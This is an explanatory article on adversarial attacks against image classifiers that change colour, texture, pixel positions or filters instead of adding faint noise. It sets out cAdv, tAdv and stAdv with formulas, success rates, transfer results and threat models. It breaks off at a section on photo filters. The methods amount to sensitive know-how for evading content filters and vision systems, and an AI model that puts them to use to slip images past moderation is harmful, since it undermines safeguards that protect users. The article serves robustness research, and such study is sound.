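# Adversarial changes to colour, texture and filters that fool image classifiers

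## What pixel norms measure and what they leave out

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. For image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the best-known kind is faint noise. An attacker changes thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, and a network that had correctly labelled the picture a dog now labels it an ostrich. Researchers first described the effect in 2013, and most later work has measured an attack by the size of the pixel change.

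Pixel norms are a poor measure of attacks on colour and texture. An attacker can warm the tones of a photograph, repaint the wall behind its subject, alter the grain of a surface or apply a phone-app filter. Such edits may change every pixel by a large amount and leave the subject as recognisable as before. Most defences, and the benchmarks that rank them, assume small pixel changes. There are good reasons for this assumption, but it means the defences may offer little protection against these edits.

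### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) comes to 150,528 values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard account of what happens next. The list passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights learned in training, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

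F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest of these numbers.

Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gives 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image, and the sign of each number shows whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

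Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image, y its correct label and η the change to the image. Every value in the image moves up or down by exactly ε. In the paper's demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

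Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny steps suffice because their effects add up across pixels. For a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have average size m, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. With ε at 4/255 and n at 150,528, that is about 2,360 times m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all of similar size, its typical effect grows only with the square root of n and comes to about 6 times m. Deep networks aren't linear, but the researchers argued that the networks' usual components keep them close to linear over short distances, and took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for this.

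The method can also adjust settings that affect the whole image instead of individual pixels. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) described an attack with three settings, a rotation angle and two shifts, and computed the gradient with respect to those. An attacker can do the same with the strength of a filter or the bend of a colour curve. With so few settings, an attacker may not need gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that trying a grid of combinations (five positions for each shift and 31 angles) worked much better than following the gradient. The grid search cut a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, from 76% to 31%.

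### What the attacker knows

A grid search needs only the model's outputs, whereas the gradient attack needs its weights. Researchers record such differences in a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model covers the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without one, nobody can falsify the claim that a defence works.

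A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. Some black-box attackers send queries and learn from the replies, which may include confidence scores or only the winning label (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021, in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*). Others prepare adversarial examples on their own model, without querying the target, and rely on transfer, which occurs when an example made for one model also fools another. Transfer is common enough to be useful. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

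Researchers nevertheless treat the white-box case as the main test of a defence. Carlini and colleagues appeal to an old principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, observed that defences that merely deny the attacker a useful gradient still fail against adversarial examples made on other models, because they don't make the boundary between the classes any safer.

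### Three measures of a pixel change

The attacker's capabilities are the harder part to pin down. An attacker who may do anything can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that then answers "dog" has made no mistake. Some limit has to keep the correct label in place. The usual choice is a norm bound, which requires that the change δ = x′ − x between the original image x and the altered image x′ have a size of at most ε. Three measures of size dominate:

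- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|).

L2 and L-infinity are both Lp norms, which have the general formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). L0 is, strictly speaking, a count, though researchers group it with the others.

Pixel norms are appealing partly because they are easy to use. A norm takes one line of code, and an attack that exceeds the limit can easily bring the image back within it. A norm also makes robustness well defined. One common definition, which Carlini and colleagues state, is the highest loss that any change within the limit can cause, averaged over images. This is hard to compute exactly, but it gives different laboratories the same quantity to estimate.

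The deeper reason for using pixel norms is that if the change is small enough, researchers can assume the altered image keeps the original's label without asking anyone to check. Goodfellow and colleagues made an argument of this kind for L-infinity. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they argued that a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. This argument covers only very small limits, and researchers soon used much larger ones.

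Few researchers who used pixel norms took them for a model of human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgments of similarity and left the search for a better one to others. Researchers later defended norm bounds as a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but thought that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail more realistic tests too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for defences, likewise treats robustness to small Lp changes as necessary but not sufficient. This position is reasonable as long as a good score is not taken as evidence of robustness to recolouring or filters.

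### Where size and appearance part ways

If someone brightens a 224 by 224 colour image by adding 10/255 to every value, and no value exceeds the maximum, the L2 size of the change is √150,528 × 10/255, or about 15.2. If an attacker instead adds noise under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the L2 size is at most √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. The table also includes a black sticker on a white area and the stripe pattern described below the table.

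| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise capped at 4/255 | up to 50,176 | up to 6.1 | up to 4/255 |
| Brightening by 10/255 | 50,176 | 15.2 | 10/255 |
| Black 20 × 20 sticker on a white area | 400 | 34.6 | 1 |
| Fine stripes moved by one stripe width | 50,176 | 388 | 1 |

The brightening is two and a half times as large in L2 norm as the largest noise the limit allows, but to a viewer it is harmless, like a slightly longer exposure. If the attacker used the gradient to choose the noise, the noise is more likely than the brightening to change the classifier's label, despite being smaller.

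The most extreme example is an image of fine vertical stripes, alternately black and white, shifted sideways by one stripe width. Every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so all 150,528 values change by the maximum. The shift therefore gets the highest possible score on all three measures, even though a viewer sees the same stripes as before.

Ordinary photographs contain many sharp changes in brightness, in hair, grass, fabric and the outlines of objects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that even a tiny shift therefore produces a huge L2 distance, and calls the one-pixel shift a blind spot of attacks that search only within an Lp limit. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested large vision models by looking up the nearest match for an image before and after a one-pixel shift. For DINOv2, the most accurate model in the comparison, the match stayed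 the same less than 85% of the time, and less than 63% when an adversary could choose the shift.

Raising ε until it covers harmless changes doesn't solve the problem, because a norm measures the size of a change but not its direction. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a rose hip. Adding noise, blurring it or altering its colour saturation, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255, leaves it a picture of a rose hip, but a fourth change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. Any limit large enough to include the blur also includes the fourth change, so a classifier that gave the same answer for every image within that limit would be wrong. A smaller limit would exclude the blur.

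*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is unnecessary because a shifted or rotated image can look much like the original yet be far from it in the norm. To test whether it is sufficient, the researchers asked 399 online participants to label small images. Separate groups saw the originals, adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, and images altered to mislead both people and the network. For handwritten digits, one of the researchers made the last set by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. People labelled the original digits correctly 95% of the time and the hand-edited ones 3% of the time. For small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 57% under an L2 limit of 6, and from 91% to 36%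 under an L-infinity limit of 0.1.

The photograph results need careful reading because the limits were loose. A limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, six times the noise cap in the example above, and an L2 of 6 spread over a 32 by 32 colour image is just as loose. Sharif and colleagues concede that tighter limits might make it impossible to fool people. The digit result is stronger because the number of altered pixels was in line with earlier attacks. Their other argument, that images can look alike and still be far apart in any norm, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

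### The move to unrestricted attacks

The idea of dropping the norm developed over about a year. Engstrom and colleagues argued in late 2017 that images separated by a small pixel distance look similar, but that images can also look similar when the distance is large. Sharif and colleagues followed in early 2018. Later that year, *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a threat model without the norm. Song and colleagues first called the resulting images "generative adversarial examples", then switched to "unrestricted adversarial examples", a name they noted other researchers had begun to use at the same time. They gave the example of a stop sign. An attacker limited to small perturbations can put stickers on an existing sign, but a real attacker might make a new one with a different font and size, which drivers would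 still read correctly.

Song and colleagues defined two sets of adversarial examples. A perturbation-based adversarial example lies within ε of a test image that the classifier gets right, and people give both images the same label but the classifier does not. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image on which people and the classifier disagree. The second set contains the first. Taken literally, it also contains every mistake the classifier makes on a realistic image, whether or not anyone intended it. Without the norm, Song and colleagues could no longer use distance to infer how people would label an image, so they paid five crowd workers to label each one and took the majority vote.

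*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that relies on human judgment alone to decide which images count. A defender's model must tell birds from bicycles or abstain, and an attacker may submit any image. The attacker wins if every human judge agrees that the image plainly shows one of the two and the model confidently names the other. The model must also classify 80% of a set of clean images correctly, which stops defenders from abstaining on everything. Before the main contest, there is a warm-up with a few fixed attacks. On the leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, one baseline network's accuracy ranges from 98.8% to 2.5% across the warm-up tests. According to the repository, the main contest will start only once defences have conclusively solved those attacks.

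Usage never quite settled. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, reserve the term for generated images that replace the original. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tried to fix the meaning for altered images with a formal definition. It begins with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gets right, and a transformation that no Lp limit on the pixels characterises. The result x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

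1. The label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. The model's label for x′ differs from that human label.
3. People's average rating of how modified the images look differs by no more than a tolerance Δ between altered and original images. Fazlija and colleagues use Δ = 0.2.

The third condition compares altered images with the source they came from rather than with an ideal natural photograph, so an attack on grainy old pictures can leave them grainy and still meet the condition. Because the condition compares averages, it describes an attack over many images better than an attack on a single image. An attack that limits its changes inside a generative model still counts as unrestricted, because the resulting pixel changes have no Lp limit.

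An image can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Sharif's hand-edited digits fail the first. People gave them the wrong label with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, so nothing about the images seems to have struck them as odd. A network that also misreads such a digit has arguably made no error. A photograph under a heavy orange filter can meet the first two conditions and fail the third, because people can see the filter but can still name the object. This second case is common. When Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people, all six of the attacks they tested failed the third condition, including three that change colour and three that use image generators. Their definition, read strictly, excludes much of what the literature calls unrestricted adversarial examples. It seems clearer to let the term cover any norm-free change that keeps the human label and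 fools the model, and to treat imperceptibility as a separate property.

Security gives another reason for the separation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't detect, and found no compelling case. They easily found attackers who didn't need this. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers make images from scratch to get advertisements past filters. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

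Sharif and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that adversarial examples are dangerous because people fail to recognise them. A guard who notices a disguise can stop the person wearing it. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree, since a subtler attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Which view applies depends on whether a person looks at the image before the system acts on it, as happens at a staffed checkpoint. If software screens uploads and no one reviews them, a garish filter that defeats the classifier works as well for the attacker as an invisible one.

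### What can replace the norm

Without a norm, an attack still needs some limit that keeps the label in place. Researchers have used four main kinds:

- A limit on the parameters of a filter or transformation allows only settings within a chosen range, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees or a bounded shift in hue.
- A perceptual distance compares images by a formula or a trained network that is meant to follow human judgments of similarity.
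- A distance in a generative model restricts how far the attacker may move within the model's compressed internal description of an image, and leaves the resulting pixels free.
- Human judgment accepts any image that enough people label in the same way.

Each alternative to pixel norms has its own weakness. A parameter range is easy to state and search, but it covers only the transformation that somebody thought of. Perceptual distances can repeat the norm's mistakes. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, a widely used similarity score with a maximum of 1, gave only 0.36 to a picture of a horse and a slightly moved and rotated copy, but 0.89 to two pictures of different animals. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that distances relying on trained networks are themselves open to adversarial attack. A limit inside a generative model is only as good as the model's representation of the class.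 Human judgment comes closest to what researchers want to measure, but it is slow and costs money for every image.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which keeps some of the norm's convenience because it needs no pretrained network and existing attack programs can use it with little modification. It takes the directions from an image towards training images of other classes, and measures how far a change moves the image along each one as a fraction of the distance at which the label would change. The threat is the largest of these fractions. Blur and noise score low even when they are large, because they don't move the image towards any particular other class. However, the measure relies on training images to locate the other classes, and in practice the distance at which the label changes is an estimate.

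## Experiments that use gradients to recolour, retexture or warp an image

Attackers can use gradients without using a pixel norm to limit how much they change an image. In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers used gradients to attack image classifiers by changing a photograph's colours, surface texture or the positions of its pixels.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the colour attack, cAdv, and the texture attack, tAdv. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the pixel-flow attack. All three are white-box attacks, and the main experiments are targeted, meaning the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Each attack uses its own substitute for the usual norm limit on pixel changes.

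### Recolouring through a colourisation network

cAdv begins by setting the photograph's colour aside. Bhattad and colleagues convert the image to CIELAB, a way of storing colour that separates lightness, L, from two colour channels, a (roughly green to red) and b (roughly blue to yellow). The L channel on its own is a greyscale version of the picture. The attack leaves L as it is and uses a neural network to supply new values for a and b.

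Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, built a network that helps people colour greyscale pictures. The user chooses colours for a few points, and the network fills in the rest in a single pass. It learned from a million images with simulated user hints. Its inputs are the greyscale image X_L, the colour hints X_ab and a mask M that records where the hints are. Its colours tend to be smooth within an object and stop at the object's outline, which suits an attacker who wants a large change that still looks natural.

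The attack joins the colourisation network C to the classifier F, and searches for hints and a mask that lead to the target class t:

M*, X*_ab = argmin J(F(C(X_L, X_ab, M; θ)), t)

J is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when F gives t a high probability, and θ is the weights of the colourisation network, which stay fixed. In each round, the attack colours the picture, runs the classifier on it, backpropagates the gradient through both networks to the hints and the mask, and adjusts them slightly. It stops once the classifier predicts t and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one round to the next.

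Nothing so far prevents the search from painting a road purple. People accept an umbrella in almost any colour but expect a road to be grey, so Bhattad and colleagues try to steer large changes towards things whose colour could plausibly vary. They do this in four steps:

1. They blur the a and b channels of the original slightly and sort its pixels into eight clusters by colour.
2. For each pixel, the colourisation network gives a probability p to every colour the pixel might have. From these they compute the pixel's entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. The entropy is 0 if the network is certain of one colour, and 3 if it finds eight colours equally likely.
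3. They average the entropy over each cluster.
4. They take the k clusters with the lowest averages and place hints there in the photograph's original colours.

Hints on the asphalt guide the network to keep it grey, while the umbrella has no hints and can change colour. The researchers write k as a subscript to cAdv and recommend k = 4 with 50 hints. A higher k spreads the hints over more of the picture and keeps the colours closer to the original. More hints also help up to a point, but with 500 the images often looked unnatural, apparently because it was hard to match so many original colours while also reaching the target class.

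This protection is not strict, because the original colours are only the starting values of the hints and the search may alter them. The main limit on cAdv is the range of colours that the colourisation network tends to produce, which still allows large changes. In the images that Bhattad and colleagues measured, the largest single pixel change averaged 0.448 for cAdv with k = 4, compared with 0.054 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The gap in L2 size was smaller, a little under threefold.

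### Pulling an image's texture towards another class

To attack texture, a program needs a number that describes it. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, supplied a widely used one, the Gram matrix. A convolutional network contains many small filters, each of which slides across the image and responds to a particular pattern. The responses of one filter form a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. If F_im is the response of filter i at position m, the Gram matrix has the entries

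G_ij = Σₘ F_im F_jm

Each entry multiplies two feature maps position by position and adds up the results. Suppose an image has only four positions, in a row. Filter A responds at the first and third, giving the map (1, 0, 1, 0), and filter B at the second and fourth, giving (0, 1, 0, 1). Then:

- G_AA = 1·1 + 0·0 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 2
- G_BB = 0·0 + 1·1 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 2
- G_AB = 1·0 + 0·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 0

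If the image is rearranged so that A's pattern fills the left half and B's the right, the maps become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The three sums are still 2, 2 and 0, so the Gram matrix is the same for the alternating and divided images. If both patterns occurred at the first and third positions, however, G_AB would rise to 2. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

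For texture this is an advantage, because a lawn has the same texture wherever the blades of grass lie. Some information about arrangement survives in practice, because Gatys and colleagues use Gram matrices from several layers. Filters in deeper layers respond to larger patches, so one of them might detect the alternation. The method is still in use, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) computes the same matrices for a range of networks.

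tAdv changes the pixels of a victim image so that its Gram matrices approach those of a second image, the texture source. Bhattad and colleagues take the feature maps from VGG-19, an older image classifier, and multiply maps from two neighbouring layers instead of two maps from the same layer. They found that this produced more natural-looking results. Because the deeper layer n has a coarser grid than layer m, they first enlarge its maps, an operation written U:

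G_ij^(m,n)(I) = Σₚ f^m_(i,p) · (U f^n)_(j,p)

Here f^m_(i,p) is the response of filter i in layer m at position p. The texture loss compares these matrices for the victim image I_v and the texture source I_t, with C as the number of filters in layer n:

L_tex = Σ_(m,n) (1/C²) Σ_ij [G_ij^(m,n)(I_v) − G_ij^(m,n)(I_t)]² / std(G_ij^(m,n)(I_v))

The division by a standard deviation is there to stop the picture from turning into something like a painting, which is what earlier texture-transfer programs set out to make. The full attack adds the classifier's loss:

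L_tAdv = α · L_tex(I_v, I_t) + β · J(F(I_v), t)

The usual settings are α = 250 and β = 0.001, which are meant to let the texture term supply most of the gradient. Taking the texture from a random image leaves obvious marks, and taking it from a random image of the target class leaves fewer. The best source was the target-class image whose features are nearest to the victim image's, because its Gram matrices are already similar and the pixels need to change less. The attack has no norm constraint and no separate term to preserve the picture's content, so the subject stays recognisable largely because optimisation stops after 14 steps, or at most three rounds of 14.

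Bhattad and colleagues also ran the attack with β = 0, which removes the classifier's gradient and leaves only the texture loss. At α = 250, the success rate against the classifier ResNet-50 fell from 98% to 25%. Texture alone moved a quarter of the images into the chosen class, which fits other evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture. At α = 500, the paper lists 99.6%, which is hard to believe because doubling α when β = 0 only doubles the whole loss. The 99.6% and the two figures after it also match the entries for β = 0.0001 to the second decimal, so a copying error seems likely.

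### Moving pixels instead of repainting them

The pixel-flow attack, which Xiao and colleagues call stAdv, gives every pixel in the new image a small arrow (Δu, Δv). The arrow points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its value. That place usually falls between pixels, so the program mixes the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones:

x′(i) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

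Here (u, v) is where the arrow points and q runs over the four pixels around it. If a black pixel (0) has a white neighbour (1) on its right and its arrow points a quarter of a pixel to the right, its new value is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The attack only blends colours from neighbouring pixels, but a quarter-pixel shift at a sharp edge still changes a value by about 16 times the common L-infinity limit of 4/255.

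The formula is differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient to the arrows. The attack minimises L_adv + τ · L_flow. The first term is the gap between the highest logit of any other class and the logit of the target class, and it reaches zero once the target class leads. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently:

L_flow = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

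Here q runs over the neighbours of pixel p. The penalty is zero when the whole picture moves sideways, because all the arrows are equal, so it limits distortion but not how far the pixels move. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) proposed a stricter alternative that limits the length of every arrow, much as L-infinity limits the change to every pixel.

In Xiao and colleagues' examples, the arrows gather along edges and on the main object. When the attack turned a mountain bike into a goldfish, a dog or a cat, nearly 90% of the movement fell on the bike. Xiao and colleagues describe the distortion as smooth, but *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the attack tended to shuffle pixels within small regions, whatever the value of τ, and did not bend the object's overall shape. If that is typical, the pixel-flow attack is more like fine noise than the word "warp" suggests.

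On small images, the attack reached the target class in at least 99.9% of cases for handwritten digits and about 99% for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs. Xiao and colleagues also tested networks that had undergone adversarial training on norm-bounded changes, apparently using images made to fool the undefended versions. The flow images fooled the defended CIFAR-10 networks 30% to 49% of the time, compared with 5% to 23% for two norm-based attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) later combined flow with recolouring by shifting only the colour components of an image.

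### The ImageNet results

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv and tAdv on ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The photographs came from ten classes, including tarantula, umbrella, pretzel and photocopier, that have little in common, so a successful attack had to make the classifier mistake one object for a very different one. They mainly attacked ResNet-50 with no defence. The attacks produced the chosen class for 98% to 100% of the images, and did as well on two other undefended networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. An older attack that randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image produced the chosen class only 1.2% of the time. That attack can vary only two numbers, so the gap reflects cAdv's greater freedom as well as its use of gradients.

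The same approach worked on a network that writes captions. The researchers added up the loss over the words of a chosen caption, and in one case they got the network to write "cat sitting" instead of "stop sign".

Transfer was much weaker, with images made on one of the three networks fooling another 18% to 35% of the time. Of the cAdv images made on ResNet-50 with k = 4, 29% fooled DenseNet-121 and 31% fooled VGG-19, compared with 17% and 11% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 5% and 9% for the pixel-flow attack. tAdv transferred best to VGG-19, at 33% and 35%. VGG-19 also supplies tAdv's texture features, so it isn't quite an unseen network, but it may simply have been easier to fool, because cAdv also transferred best to it.

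The next table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier got wrong. All the images were made to fool the undefended ResNet-50. The middle columns show how many still fooled it after being cleaned up with JPEG compression at quality 75, a reduction to 4 bits per colour channel, or smoothing over 3 by 3 pixels. The last two columns show how many also fooled a larger network and an adversarially trained version of that network.

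| Attack | ResNet-50 | After JPEG | After 4-bit colour | After smoothing | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.9% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% | 12.7% | 28.6% | 21.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Pixel flow | 100% | 17.6% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| cAdv, k = 1 | 100% | 52.3% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
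| cAdv, k = 2 | 99.9% | 46.6% | 42.8% | 46.5% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 99.8% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| cAdv, k = 8 | 99.8% | 38.2% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| tAdv, α = 250, one round | 99.0% | 32.9% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| tAdv, α = 1000, three rounds | 100% | 35.2% | 61.4% | 39.7% | 22.3% | 6.9% |

JPEG compression works mostly by discarding fine detail, so it leaves much of cAdv's broad, smooth changes in place. With k = 1, just over half of cAdv's images still fooled the network after compression, against 11.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The comparison somewhat favours cAdv, because Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to make the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slight disturbance can push the image back. cAdv keeps changing the image until the classifier's confidence levels off. cAdv's advantage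 was less clear with other clean-up methods. After a reduction to 5 bits per channel, repeated gradient-sign steps still succeeded 87% of the time, more than any version of cAdv.

cAdv did much worse against JPEG in a later test. In *TRAIL*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made cAdv images on a small network, MobileNet-v2, and only 11.1% succeeded against a JPEG defence, the lowest rate of the eight attacks compared. The network and set-up were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result of 52%, which applies to one network and one setting of cAdv.

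Adversarial training probably has little to do with the low success of cAdv in the last column of the table, which is at most 19.4%. The cAdv images were made to attack ResNet-50, and the ordinary ResNet-152 resisted them about equally well. Adversarial training did make a difference against tAdv, whose success fell from between 11% and 22% on the ordinary network to between 2% and 7% on the adversarially trained one. One plausible reason is that tAdv adds fine detail, as norm-bounded noise does, whereas the changes made by cAdv are smooth.

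Fazlija and colleagues used cAdv to attack a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The attack succeeded on 30.8% of 2,966 images, even though any wrong label counted as a success. This is far below the near-perfect rates on undefended networks, so training against small pixel changes seems to offer some protection against recolouring. An attacker who tuned cAdv to the defended network could well do better, since the researchers kept the settings that cAdv's inventors had chosen for an undefended network. They also used images that the defended network had classified with high confidence, which may have lowered the success rate.

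### The blue road and the colours of a class

Bhattad and colleagues also tried a cruder version of cAdv that leaves out the hints and adjusts the weights of the colourisation network itself. The network is then no longer constrained to natural colours, and the images look wrong to a person. In one photograph of a car, the grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the image "tench", a kind of fish, although the car was still plainly visible. Images altered to be classified as "golf cart" took on a green tint all over.

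The researchers hypothesise that the classifier associates certain colours with certain classes. Photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass, and they suggest that the blue led the classifier to identify a fish in the sea, although the tench lives in fresh water. The idea is plausible, and they report that the colours often matched those common in photographs of the target class. However, the attack changed the whole image at once and tuned every change to the classifier, so some subtler pattern may have mattered more than the blue. Colouring the same road the same blue, without using the classifier to guide the change, would be a simple test. Bhattad and colleagues left further study of the effect to future work.

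Their second hypothesis is that classifiers may respond unpredictably to isoluminant patches, where colour changes but lightness stays the same. An isoluminant edge disappears in a greyscale copy of the picture. The researchers saw such patches in all versions of cAdv. They argued that classifiers trained on ImageNet have probably never seen them, because most colour changes in natural images occur along edges.

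Measurements of natural scenes weaken this argument. Hansen and Gegenfurtner analysed more than 700 calibrated colour images in *Independence of color and luminance edges in natural scenes* and found that isoluminant edges do occur, and are no rarer than edges in lightness alone. However, *How redundant are luminance and chrominance information in natural scenes?* describes the literature as contradictory and cites work in which lightness defines most edges and colour adds little. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* says that how people use the two together to pick out objects is also far from solved. "Never seen" therefore looks too strong, although calibrated images of natural scenes may differ from the web photographs in ImageNet.

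cAdv holds the lightness channel fixed, so every change it makes is isoluminant or nearly so. Edge statistics therefore cannot show whether isoluminant patches in the successful images caused the success. To test that, researchers would have to compare cAdv with an equally free attack that can also change lightness.

### What white-box success says about real attackers

A white-box success rate near 100% means that, for almost every photograph tested, a program can find a recolouring or retexturing that produces the chosen wrong label. This shows that classifiers fail on more than faint noise, and it applies directly to any attacker who has the weights, for instance because the target system runs a publicly available model. The clean-up results also depend on what the attacker knows. In the JPEG test, the attack took no account of the compression. Xiao and colleagues tested attacks that ignored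 the defence and attacks that accounted for it, using a 3 by 3 blur. When the attack ignored the blur, blurring restored the correct label for roughly half of the CIFAR-10 images. When they added the blur to the network and attacked the combination, the success rate returned to nearly 100%. Survival rates like the 52% for cAdv therefore describe an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

These attacks work less well when the attacker doesn't have the weights. Xue and colleagues ran cAdv on three networks and found success rates of 96% to 98% on the network under attack, but averages of only 30% to 33% on seven others. Those seven also got about 10% of the unaltered photographs wrong, so the attack doesn't account for all of their errors. Error rates rose even less for newer and larger models. CLIP, which matches images with text, misclassified 31% of the originals and 39% to 40% of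 the cAdv images. LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, misclassified 7% of the originals and 8% to 9% of the cAdv images. Xue and colleagues conclude that attacks of this family are highly effective with the weights and perform poorly without them.

An attack that transfers poorly may still be good enough for someone who can try several images. If each image had an independent 30% chance of fooling a filter, three different images would give a 66% chance that at least one got through. Real attempts aren't independent, because an object that is hard to disguise in one picture may be hard to disguise in the next. Even so, someone who can keep uploading needs a much lower success rate per image than someone with a single attempt.

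Attacks transfer to other networks far less often when they must produce a particular wrong label than when any wrong label will do. A person trying to get a banned picture past a filter only needs the filter to miss it, but an attacker who wants a system to read a stop sign as a speed limit needs that specific mistake. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared several newer attacks that use image generators. The best produced the chosen label for 85.5% of images on ViT-B, the vision transformer it was made for. On seven other networks and versions of networks, no attack in the comparison exceeded 1.5%.

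White-box success also doesn't show whether people notice the changes, and results from human studies of cAdv images conflict. Participants in the original study had trouble picking out the altered image, while participants in a study by Fazlija and colleagues mostly rated such images as modified.

All these experiments edit a digital file. The attacker sets the colour or position of individual pixels, and the classifier receives exactly those values. An attacker who uploads a picture to a website has the same control, but one who wants to fool a camera has to change the object or the light that falls on it, and cannot move one pixel by a quarter of its width.

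## Experiments with photo filters, colour shifts and lighting curves

People usually edit photographs with tools such as warmth sliders and phone app filters, which apply one rule across the whole image rather than setting each pixel separately. A filter has only a few parameters, such as its strength or an angle on the colour wheel. An attacker can try different settings until the classifier gives a wrong label, often without knowing the model's weights.

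People filter photographs all the time, and some of the results will fool a classifier by accident, whereas nobody adds adversarial noise to a photograph unintentionally. Judging an attack that searches over filters therefore requires knowing how often the same filters cause errors when applied without a search.

### How two numbers can change every pixel

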